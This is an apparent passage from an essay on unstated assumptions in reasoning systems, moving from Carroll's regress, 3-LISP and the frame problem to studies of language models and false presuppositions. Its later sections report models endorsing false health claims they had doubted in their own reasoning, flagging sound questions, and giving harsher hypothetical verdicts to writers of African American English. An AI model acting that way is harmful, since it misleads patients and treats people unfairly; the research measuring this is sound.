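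He goes further and says that explanations of this sort are the basic ones in cognitive science. Without instructions, a system's knowledge would never lead to behavior, and the system wouldn't have representations in the first place. For example, A's stored base rate produces an answer only because A also runs a procedure that multiplies odds by ten, and A may not represent that procedure.

### Extracting a model of the world from behavior

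With B, an outsider recovers one number from one rule. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an outsider can recover far more from an agent that is good at pursuing many different goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and some people would say that any policy for choosing actions implicitly contains one. Richens and colleagues define a world model narrowly, as something that gives, for each state of the environment and each action, the approximate probability of each possible next state.

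Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the current state in full, and its policy is a fixed function that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can have several parts that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of parts is the goal's depth. The agent counts as sufficiently general if, for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, its chance of success on each of these goals is at least 90% of the best possible.

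Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and swings shut again afterwards. An outsider who doesn't know the 70% can extract it by giving the robot a choice. If the robot turns left first, it succeeds if at most 50 of its next 100 pushes open the door. If it turns right first, it succeeds if more than 50 do. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so a competent robot picks the likelier option and turns right. The outsider repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 50. With 90, the robot turns left. As she raises the number, a perfect robot switches from right to left at 70, so she can infer from its first turns alone that the door opens on about 70 pushes in 100.

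An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, but the theorem limits the resulting error. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the outsider's estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201, because it consists of the first turn, the 100 pushes and their 100 results. When p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.05 with 100 pushes and about 0.15 with ten. The outsider can therefore learn more about the world from an agent that can handle longer goals. She can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state and action.

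Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behavior, using longer records to make some agents more competent. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, although the environment was very small.

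*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. An agent cannot do more than half as well as possible without the information, even by randomizing its choices, though an outsider's estimates are less accurate for an agent that randomizes than for one that doesn't.

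Agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that chooses perfectly for such goals whatever the transition probabilities are. Its policy is the same for all transition probabilities, so no procedure could recover them from it.

The theorem is stronger than the result about doorstops. An observer can attribute beliefs to a doorstop without learning anything about the door, but the outsider can use the robot to find the true probability to within a known error. If the robot is as competent as the theorem requires, its behavior must contain information about how the door works.

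But this doesn't show that anything inside the robot stands for the 70%. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model. They make no claim about what the agent knows or whether it uses the model to plan. Suppose the robot chooses its first turn from a table with an entry for each number the outsider might offer, "right" for every number below 70 and "left" from 70 up. The outsider can easily recover the 70% from this robot. Yet each entry is only a "left" or a "right", and the robot looks up one entry at a time, so like B, it gives the right answers because of a fact it never represents.

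A table that covers the outsider's questions about one door needs only about 100 entries, but Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table for all of them would soon be too large to store. An agent that handles a wide range of deep goals with limited memory has to reuse something, and reusing a stored probability would save memory. This is a good reason to expect representations in general agents, but it depends on memory limits, which are not part of the theorem. The agent could also reuse a set of procedures, as the network that makes legal knight moves does.

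Researchers who look inside an agent usually intervene on its supposed world model and check that the agent behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues suspect that this method is circular, because expecting the agent to adapt in this way already assumes that it has a causal model of its world. Their objection is fair if the aim is to prove that all competent agents must have world models. It is much weaker when the question is whether one particular robot uses a stored 70%, because the robot can fail the test.

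A simpler experiment can sometimes tell the two robots apart. An experimenter oils the hinge so that the door opens on 95% of pushes, and tells each robot the new rate. Before this change, nobody could have distinguished the robots by watching which way they turned. Now a robot that calculates its choices from a stored probability, and can update that probability, will switch at 95, while the robot with the table will still switch at 70.

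## Whether some assumptions must go unstated

System A, the medical program that stores the base rate of a disease, multiplies the odds by ten after every positive result, and nothing in it represents why ten is the right number. Suppose the clinic switches to a test that still detects 90% of ill people but also gives a positive result for 18% of healthy people. A positive result is now only five times as likely for someone who is ill as for someone who is healthy, so A should output about 4.8%, but it still outputs 9.2%. An engineer can fix this by storing the two percentages and having A divide one by the other. A still wouldn't represent the procedure it uses to divide the percentages and multiply the odds. She could store the formula too, but then A would need a procedure for carrying out formulas.

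It looks as if she will never finish, and there is an old argument that she can't.

### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the Tortoise pick a short piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

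The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, whose truth he might fail to see, so Achilles writes it down as D. The Tortoise grants D too, and they go on to E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached step one thousand and one, and the Tortoise says there are several million more to come.

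Each time Achilles says that Z follows, the Tortoise treats the remark as another sentence to write in the notebook. He will accept any number of sentences about inferring Z from the premises, but he never infers it.

According to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to Carroll's dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), nobody replied to the dialogue in his lifetime, though logicians had replied at once to a puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic. One common reading, given in the headnote to an online edition, is that no logical inference can be justified. That reading concerns what entitles us to believe the conclusion, Z. The dialogue also raises a question about mechanism, namely what a reasoner needs besides premises to reach Z at all.

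Achilles was wrong to agree that C was missing. *Logic, Language, and Calculus* (2020) attributes his mistake to a confusion between two languages. Modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer q from p and "if p then q", belongs to the metalanguage, which we use to talk about the sentences of an argument. C is a sentence of the object language, in which the argument is written. Adding C to the premises doesn't let a reasoner assert the conclusion on its own, as the rule does.

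### The argument for any reasoning system

Nothing in this depends on tortoises. The general argument runs as follows:

1. To draw a conclusion from stored premises, a system has to apply some operation to them.
2. If we add the operation's rule to the premises, the system needs an operation to draw the conclusion from the enlarged set.
3. A finite system can't keep adding rules forever.
4. So whenever a system draws a conclusion, it applies some operation that isn't working as a premise.

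The first premise is hard to deny. A system that already has the conclusion in memory retrieves it instead of drawing it, but retrieval is also an operation.

The second premise is true, but the operation it calls for may be the same one as before. Suppose a system stores a general statement of modus ponens: whenever p and "if p then q" are both true, q is true. To get from this statement to Z, the system has to apply it to the case in hand and detach the result, which takes modus ponens again. So a system can contain a sentence that states the rule it is applying. The conclusion is therefore about how an operation works, and allows that the system may also describe that operation. The system would still reach Z without the sentence, but if it kept the sentence and lost the operation, it would fail to reach Z, as the Tortoise does.

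The third premise is more than the argument needs. Even if Achilles had an infinite notebook and wrote down C, D, E and all the rest, the Tortoise still wouldn't have accepted Z, because every entry would be one more sentence. Unlimited memory wouldn't help a machine either.

### Does the operation carry information?

The logician Kurt Gödel told his students at Notre Dame that they could apply rules of inference "purely mechanically". According to *Logic Lectures* (2017), an edition of the course, someone applying modus ponens needs to know only that the second premise contains the symbol for "if ... then" and that the part before the symbol matches the first premise. A machine could compare the shapes and copy out the part after the symbol. Such a machine may seem to have only a disposition to copy, and to assume nothing.

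Cummins's answer, that a system can have information by running a rule, also works here, because a machine can run a bad rule and so treat a false principle as true. Imagine a machine that finds the second part of an if-then sentence among its premises and copies out the first part. From "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", it concludes that it is raining, which is wrong if the street is wet only because somebody has just washed it.

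The objection does matter for the good machine, though, because modus ponens is reliable in Denver and Miami alike, and for every disease and test, while A's factor of ten is reliable only for one test. The regress guarantees that a system uses some operation that isn't a premise, but that operation might assume only logic. In principle, a system could state every fact about altitude or disease that its conclusions depend on and leave only logic and arithmetic to its operations. We would need experiments, not Carroll's argument, to find out whether any actual system is like that.

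A physical machine relies on some facts that could have been otherwise. For example, it has to keep A unchanged in memory while it reads B. Storing the sentence "my memory is reliable" would not protect A, because the sentence could survive while A was corrupted. An engineer could add a circuit that checks the memory for errors, but then the machine would rely on the circuit.

### Programs that interpret themselves

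In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) described 3-LISP, a language whose programs can inspect and change how the computer runs them. This looks like a way out of the regress, because an ordinary program can't inspect its interpreter, which Smith calls part of the "tacit background" of the program's reasoning.

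Smith saw that a system must act on its description of itself, not just contain it. Suppose we want a theorem prover to assume P whenever it can't prove that P is false. We could add this policy to the prover's premises as a sentence. The prover could then reason about a system that follows the policy, but it wouldn't follow the policy itself, just as the Tortoise accepted C and did nothing with it. Likewise, Smith says, if he falls out of his canoe and works out that he should lean downstream when leaving an eddy, the discovery is worthless unless he leans downstream next time.

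3-LISP includes a program, also written in 3-LISP, that describes how 3-LISP programs run. The language connects this description to the running program. At any point, a user's program can call a special procedure that receives the expression the computer is working on, the current values of the variables, and a record of what remains to be done. The procedure can alter any of these, and the computation then continues from the altered version. For example, a program can replace the standard rule for looking up a variable's value.

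But something also has to run the program that contains the description. In 3-LISP's official account, a second copy of the program runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on without end. Jim des Rivières (1983) explained in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* how a finite computer can do this. Above a certain level, every copy only runs the standard code of the copy below, so a single fixed processor, which he calls G, can replace all of those copies. An ordinary program runs directly on G. A program that inserts its own code one level up needs one copy between itself and G, and a program that does so two levels up needs two. If there turn out to be too few copies, G can restart the computation with another one in between.

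G stays the same and runs the topmost copy, however many copies there are. G might be a program that another program runs, but this has to end somewhere. Des Rivières and Smith point out in a joint draft of *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* that in a finite tower the hardware runs one of the levels, so no further program runs that level.

3-LISP's description of itself does not explain, at any level, how to add. When the self-describing program reaches a plus sign, it adds the numbers using the plus sign one level up, and the copy at that level does the same. The numbers get added only because G or the hardware adds them. If the hardware started adding wrongly, every level would add wrongly too, but the description would stay the same.

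We could write out addition as a procedure for combining digits and carrying, but that procedure would rely on some simpler step it doesn't spell out, such as comparing two digits. Des Rivières observes that a language can have several descriptions of itself, each of which makes some details explicit and leaves others implicit. The one for LISP 1.5, an ancestor of 3-LISP, shows how variables get their values but not how the computer keeps track of what to do next. The one for 3-LISP shows both, but leaves out how the computer handles errors and reclaims unused memory. Smith accepts that a finite mechanism can't make everything explicit. When a program reflects, he says, it makes part of its background explicit, but "a new background fills in" to support the reflection.

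### Not all at once, or never?

"Some assumption always goes unstated" can mean two different things. It can mean that in every inference, some assumption or other does its work without being a premise. It can also mean that there is one particular assumption that can never be a premise in any inference. If U(a, i) means that assumption a goes unstated in inference i, the two claims are:

- Not all at once: ∀i ∃a U(a, i)
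- Never: ∃a ∀i U(a, i)

The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa. Smith alludes to the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of human knowledge to a boat that sailors have to rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank, but they need other planks to stand on while they do it. It doesn't follow that some plank must stay in place forever.

Carroll's regress supports only the claim that a system's assumptions cannot all be stated at once. The engineer who worked on System A could make the factor of ten explicit, then the division, then the formula, but at each stage something else remained unstated. Even modus ponens can be a premise if the system uses a different operation to draw conclusions. For example, a machine could reason with truth tables, listing the four ways in which p and q can be true or false. Both p and "if p then q" are true in only one of the four, and q is true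 in that one, so the machine concludes q. The machine has an instruction for checking rows but none for modus ponens, which it could store as a sentence and use like any other premise.

A given machine never changes its hardware, so the same lowest operation is at work in all its inferences, but this doesn't show that some assumptions can never be stated. The machine can represent what that operation does and use the information elsewhere. For example, a program can store the fact that its chip divides wrongly by certain numbers and then avoid those divisions, even though it runs on that chip.

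A system may be unable to represent a particular fact, as System B cannot represent the base rate, but B's limitation comes from its design.

People often move from the claim that stating a precept isn't enough to apply it to the claim that some precepts can't be stated. Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took Carroll's lesson to be that learning to infer means "learning to do something". Winch added that no set of explicit precepts can sum up a form of human activity. Carroll's dialogue supports him if he meant the first claim, but it gives no reason to believe the second.

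The regress also doesn't restrict what an outsider can say about a system. Wand and Friedman's *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* describes 3-LISP's tower of interpreters without using reflection.

### Hinge propositions

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* responds to G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know that he had two hands and that the earth had existed for many years before he was born. Wittgenstein thought it was odd to call this knowledge, because we don't normally check such things but rely on them when we check something else. A historian who doubts the date of a battle compares documents, and it doesn't occur to her to wonder whether the earth existed at the time. Wittgenstein compared these propositions to hinges, which must stay in place for the door to turn.

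Anyone can state that the earth is very old, and a geologist can use it as a premise, so a hinge isn't hidden in the way that the Tortoise's missing step is. It is a hinge for historians because they don't question it in their inquiries. Wittgenstein also compared such certainties to a riverbed, which guides the water but can shift over time, so he didn't think that every hinge had to remain one.

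Danièle Moyal-Sharrock instead reads Wittgenstein's hinges as ways of acting rather than propositions. An example is reaching for a cup without wondering whether you have a hand. The sentence "I have two hands" only describes the certainty shown in acting this way. If she is right, hinges are much closer to information that a system doesn't represent. Annalisa Coliva replies that hinges are propositions, but ones that serve as norms for judging evidence. Hinges seem to have logical consequences, which is one reason to favor a view like hers. If the earth existed long before I was born, it existed the day before I was born, and it is hard to see how a way of acting could entail that.

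Skeptics can reply to either reading that a proposition may be indispensable to our inquiries and still be false. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use hinges to refute skepticism, but it doesn't undermine the claim that inquiry depends on hinges.

### Searle's Background

John Searle's argument in *Intentionality* (1983) is closer to Carroll's. Searle held that beliefs, desires and rules can work only with the support of what he called the Background, a set of capacities that don't represent anything. Elsewhere he gives the example of the word "cut". If someone asks you to cut the grass and you use a cake knife, you have misunderstood, although "cut" seems to have the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake". We could add a sentence explaining how people cut grass, but you would have to understand that sentence too, and Searle thinks the explanations have to end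 in things people simply know how to do.

Searle applied this to skill. A ski instructor tells beginners to put their weight on the downhill ski. Searle thought that an expert no longer follows this instruction, even unconsciously, because the expert's body has learned through practice what to do.

Many cognitive scientists would answer that an expert's brain may well represent the slope and the position of her weight without her being aware of it. The regress argument can't settle this disagreement, because it requires only that some capacity not be a representation. That capacity could be as modest as matching two symbols, and everything we ordinarily call skiing could be built from representations on top of it. We need evidence about skiers to find out how much of skiing belongs to the Background.

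Searle didn't claim that the Background can't be put into words. You can form the belief that your desk is solid, and you may consider whether it is if it ever gives way. He argued that your confidence in the desk wasn't working as a belief before then, when you just leaned on it.

### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified a difficulty for programs that reason about actions in formal logic. Suppose a program has the rules that painting an object changes its color and that moving an object changes its position. A red object is in the house. The program paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. We would expect the program to conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, it can conclude only that the object is in the garden, because the rules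 don't rule out that moving an object changes its color.

The programmer can add a rule saying that an action doesn't change a property. But most actions don't change most properties, so with M actions and N properties she will need almost M × N of these rules. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules.

She would do better with a single default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If she later tells the program that an object moved into a pot of paint does change color, the program has to be able to withdraw the conclusion that the color stayed the same. Researchers spent years developing logics that allow this, partly because early versions gave absurd results even in very simple stories. According to the encyclopedia,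 the technical problem is now more or less solved.

Philosophers took up a broader version. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The bomb is on the wagon too, so the robot is blown up after pulling the wagon out. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot finishes proving that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. A third robot has instructions to ignore irrelevant consequences, and the bomb goes off while it is still listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

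Many practical programs avoid this by changing only the entries that an action is known to affect, a strategy that the AI researcher Drew McDermott called "sleeping dog". A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates its record of where the cup is and leaves the rest of its database alone. In effect it assumes that the teapot hasn't moved, although it contains no sentence stating this. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's record of where the spoon is will now be wrong. The robot leaves such assumptions unstated because stating and checking everything would take too long, but because of Carroll's regress, even a robot with unlimited time would leave something unstated.

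Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus doubted that rules could tell a robot which facts are relevant. If a robot has taken a cup off a shelf, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, but it matters that the shelf is bare if the robot is cleaning the cupboard. The robot therefore has to recognize its situation, and Dreyfus argued that it can do this only by picking out relevant features, which depend on a broader situation that it must also recognize. One reply is that people often overlook relevant facts, as novice chess players do, so a robot needs only a rough cut-off for which facts to consider. Fodor fairly answered that this doesn't tell us where to put the cut-off, but his answer leaves open whether a good one exists. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, thinks that the problems philosophers discuss under this name are only superficially related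 to the original one.

Fodor also questioned the default assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so when he switches off the fridge, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. The default works only if the programmer has chosen sensible properties to track. If a robot's database has entries for color and position but none for fridgeons, everything the robot concludes about change depends on that choice, which need not be written anywhere in the database.

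## Information stated in a prompt and information it takes for granted

The wording of a question can put an assumption into a conversation, just as the choice of what to track can put one into a robot's database. Linguists call content that a sentence takes for granted a presupposition. Someone who asks "Has Thomas found out that Anna skipped school?" wants to know about Thomas and takes it for granted that Anna skipped school. "Has Anna skipped school again?" presupposes that she has done it before. Both examples come from the annotator instructions in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of how language models handle political questions.

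The standard test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence and check whether it still takes the same information for granted. "Anna has stopped smoking" states that she doesn't smoke now and takes for granted that she used to. "Anna hasn't stopped smoking" no longer states that she has given up, but still takes for granted that she used to smoke. Ordinary implications don't carry over to the negated sentence. "Anna bought a red car" implies that she bought a car, but "Anna didn't buy a red car" leaves open whether she bought a car at all.

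You can't reject a question's presupposition by answering "no". If someone asks whether Anna has stopped smoking and you know she never started, both "yes" and "no" will mislead, so you have to object to the question.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether sentences or people presuppose things. *Philosophy of Language*, an MIT course handout, attributes the view that one sentence presupposes another to Gottlob Frege, and the view that people presuppose things to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. For Stalnaker and Lewis, the presuppositions of a conversation are what its participants believe or otherwise accept. If they are right, an unstated presupposition may still be represented in the participants' minds.

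### Accommodation

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, pointed out that it is surprisingly hard to go wrong in conversation by presupposing too much. If you tell a colleague that all Fred's children are asleep, and she didn't know he had any, she will probably just take it that he does and carry on. Lewis called this accommodation. When somebody says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects.

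Accommodation explains why "Fred has children, and all Fred's children are asleep" sounds normal, while "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd. In the second sentence, the listener has already accepted that Fred has children before the speaker says so.

Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines which moves are correct. A batter may walk to first base after four balls, but if he walks after three, that doesn't make it true that there were four. In conversation, however, the score tends to change so that whatever people say counts as correct.

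Accommodation, or accepting what a speaker takes for granted, saves time because those assumptions are mostly true. It also lets people accept a false claim without considering whether it is true. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) cites research finding that presuppositions often persuaded people more than direct assertions did.

The MIT handout questions whether people, who may accept a presupposition to fill a gap in what they know, would also give up an existing belief for one. A colleague who knows that Fred is childless will probably say so if a speaker takes it for granted that he has children.

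### A barn that wasn't in the film

Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a short videotape of a car accident and then gave them ten questions about it. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car had been going when it passed the barn on the country road. She asked the other half the same question without mentioning the barn, which did not appear in the film. A week later she asked all the students whether they had seen a barn, and 13 of the 75 in the first group (17.3%) said yes, compared with 2 of the 75 in the second (2.7%).

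Perhaps the students only remembered hearing the word "barn". To check, Loftus showed another 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. She asked one group questions that presupposed five things absent from the film, such as a barn with a station wagon parked in front of it. She asked a second group directly whether they had seen each thing, and a third group nothing about them. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions:

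| What students were asked right after the film | Average share who later said they had seen the absent item |
|---|---|
| Questions that presupposed it | 29.2% |
| Direct questions about it | 15.6% |
| Nothing about it | 8.4% |

The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, so presupposing the barn had an effect beyond that of mentioning it. The difference between the last two groups wasn't statistically significant.

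Loftus thought the students added the barn to their memory of the event and later answered from the altered memory. They might instead have remembered the question and inferred that nobody would ask about passing a barn if there hadn't been one. Another of her experiments is some evidence against this second explanation. After showing a film of eight demonstrators disrupting a class, she asked some students about the leader of the "four" demonstrators and others about the leader of the "twelve". A week later, the two groups recalled 6.40 and 8.85 demonstrators on average. Only 10% of each group answered with the number from their question, and without them the averages still differed, at 6.67 and 8.50. The other students weren't simply repeating the number, although they may have used a half-remembered one as a guide.

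On either explanation, a student who says a week later that she saw a barn now represents the barn explicitly, because she can report it and reason from it. This is so even though the question introduced the barn without asserting that it existed.

### False presuppositions put to language models

A patient who asks an AI system which sugar-free diet will starve her tumor takes for granted that some diet will. The system may know a lot about diets and still do harm by answering. For *Cancer-Myth*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, three cancer physicians reviewed models' answers to questions from real patients. They found the answers generally accurate, but the models often failed to notice or address false presuppositions in the questions.

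The team then built a set of 585 expert-verified cancer questions with false presuppositions. No model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the false presupposition in more than 43% of the questions. The questions were designed to make models fail, so this figure doesn't measure how often models fail ordinary patients.

Adding a warning to the prompt and automatically tuning its wording raised the correction rate to as much as 80%. But with such warnings, models also reported false presuppositions in 41% of 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained none. Suppose that one in ten patient questions has a false presupposition and that both rates hold in ordinary use. Out of 1,000 questions, a model would rightly correct 80 and wrongly correct 369, so more than four in five of its corrections would be mistakes. The warning seems to make models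 more likely to report false presuppositions in general, without making them much better at telling which questions contain them.

One might expect models that reason at length before answering to do better. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests:

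- a neutral question
- a question that hints at belief in the claim
- a question that takes the claim for granted
- a request for an article supporting it
- a demand for such an article with evidence

Models with reasoning switched on were 2 to 11% more accurate overall than the same models without it, but they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When users demanded an article, the failure rate rose to between 37% and 70%.

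Some of the improvement on false claims came with lower accuracy on true ones. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, went from 55% to 67% accuracy on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest model in the study, gained five points on false claims and lost only one on true ones, which looks more like a real gain in judgment.

Not all of these failures involve accommodation. A model that writes the article a user demands may be following instructions, much as a debater argues for an assigned side. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported false claims, and in 57% of them the model had expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning. In many of these cases, the model had put the doubtful claim into words and then endorsed it. Lewis's colleague, by contrast, expressed no doubts about whether Fred had children.

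A comparison of the neutral questions with those that take the claim for granted resembles Loftus's comparison of asking with presupposing. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* makes a similar one by setting direct political questions against loaded ones. But neither comparison tells us whether presupposing a claim affects a model more than asserting it does. For that, researchers would have to give a model the same false claim in both forms, for example:

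- Asserted: "Cutting out sugar starves tumors. Which foods should I avoid?"
- Presupposed: "Which foods should I avoid to starve my tumor?"

Models often go along with false presuppositions, but they might accept the same claims just as readily when a user states them outright. No published test seems to compare the two cases, so we can't yet say that presupposing a claim makes models more likely to accept it.

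### Information in the form of a message

The way people write also conveys information that they neither state nor presuppose. In African American English, "he be working late" means that he usually works late. A reader may guess something about the writer's background from the "be", even though the sentence is about when he works.

In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested how language models of the time responded to such cues. They gave the models passages in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like, what jobs they might have, and how a court should treat them. The models tended to match the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. But when a prompt stated a person's race, the models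 described Black people much more favorably.

Developers have long since replaced those models, so the study is evidence of what can happen rather than of what current systems do. A test for racial bias that only names people's races would have missed the effect, so the study is still relevant to anyone designing such a test.

The study doesn't establish that the models inferred the writers' race. The models may have inferred it without saying so, or they may have linked features of the dialect directly to jobs and verdicts, with no internal state that represented race. Either process could produce the same verdicts.

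### The car has to be there

Models can also make mistakes by leaving out something that a task takes for granted. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked the AI assistants Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash his car. All four told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). A follow-up by the company Opper AI found that only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

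It seems natural to conclude that most models ignore the need to have the car there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found that this isn't quite right. They took seven open models, varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and calculated a score from the probabilities that each model gave to the two answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The model favors walking if s is above zero and driving if it is below. They also calculated the score for trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop scores, but from a lower starting point:

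s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

The average shift, δ, ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, so the car wash moved every model toward driving. In six of the seven, however, the short distance had a stronger effect, and those models began to recommend driving only when the distance reached somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer, but the need for the car wasn't decisive there either. Its preference for walking was weaker than the other models' to begin with. Even for a coffee shop 10 meters away, its score was only 0.9, which makes walking about two and a half times as likely as driving. A shift of −2.5 lowers the score to about −1.6, which makes driving about five times as likely as walking.

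By this report's test of influence, something about the car wash influenced all seven models, including those that said to walk. But the car-wash and coffee-shop prompts differ in several words, so some of the shift may come from an association between "car" and "drive" rather than an inference about where the car has to be.

Li and colleagues therefore also wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differ in a single fact. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Each prompt offers a quick option and one that allows for the hidden constraint, and changing the fact reverses which option human raters prefer. If a model chooses the second option with probability p₁ when the constraint applies and p₀ when it doesn't, its selectivity is

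S = p₁ − p₀

A model that always chooses the second option is right every time the constraint applies, but its selectivity is zero. The team tested ten models, using the versions available in July 2026. Four of them illustrate the range:

| | Constraint applies (p₁) | Constraint doesn't apply (p₀) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
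| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human scores are slightly inflated because the same ratings determined which pairs to keep. Even so, the best model did about as well as the raters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't use unstated preconditions. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but often acted on one that wasn't there, and it would have received a perfect score on an ordinary accuracy test.

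Models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as in the original question. They chose correctly in these cases 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of constraint. When the task was to have new tires put on a car at a shop across the street, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

The researchers also used these pairs to compare stated and unstated information. They added either a clause stating the precondition, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry, or an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's fabric. Stating the precondition raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 16 points, GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 and Qwen3-32B's by 11. No other model's score rose by more than seven points, because the other models already acted on most of these preconditions when the prompt left them unstated.

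Telling models to look for preconditions helped much less. Across four models and three kinds of instruction, only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by four points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions its goal required mainly made it act on constraints that didn't apply, much as the warnings about cancer questions made models correct questions that were already sound.

### Knowing the precondition and acting on it

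A model might miss a precondition because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't apply what it knows. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes with 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station. They surrounded each problem with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate, and selected requests that a strong model had failed. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight stayed below 30%.

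In many failures, the model identified the problem but proceeded anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of its answers. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact without the original task. Each model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. They conclude that the framing of the task suppresses knowledge the models have.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the follow-up used only cases in which the model had already recognized the problem. We would expect the model to have the knowledge in those cases. Each of the 12 models also gave answers that didn't mention the problem at all, in 29% to 60% of cases depending on the model, and the follow-up didn't test what the models knew in those.

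The team also found that models scored much higher when a prompt told them to check whether a task is feasible. But every request in the benchmark is impossible, so a model could also improve by becoming more likely to treat any request as impossible, and the paired tests give good reason to worry about this.

### Unstated in the prompt, represented in the model

A model can represent something its prompt leaves unstated, as Gemma did with the spider. GLM-5.1 even states what the prompt left out when it points out that a plan can't work before carrying it out. Neither is a case of inexplicit information in Cummins's sense.

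A model that answers "drive" without giving a reason may have an internal state representing that the car must be at the car wash, or it may have learned to answer "drive" when a question mentions washing a car. We can't tell which from the answer alone. A model that answers "walk" might also represent the need for the car but give it too little weight. Li and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the models, and suggest probing and patching on pairs like theirs as a next step.

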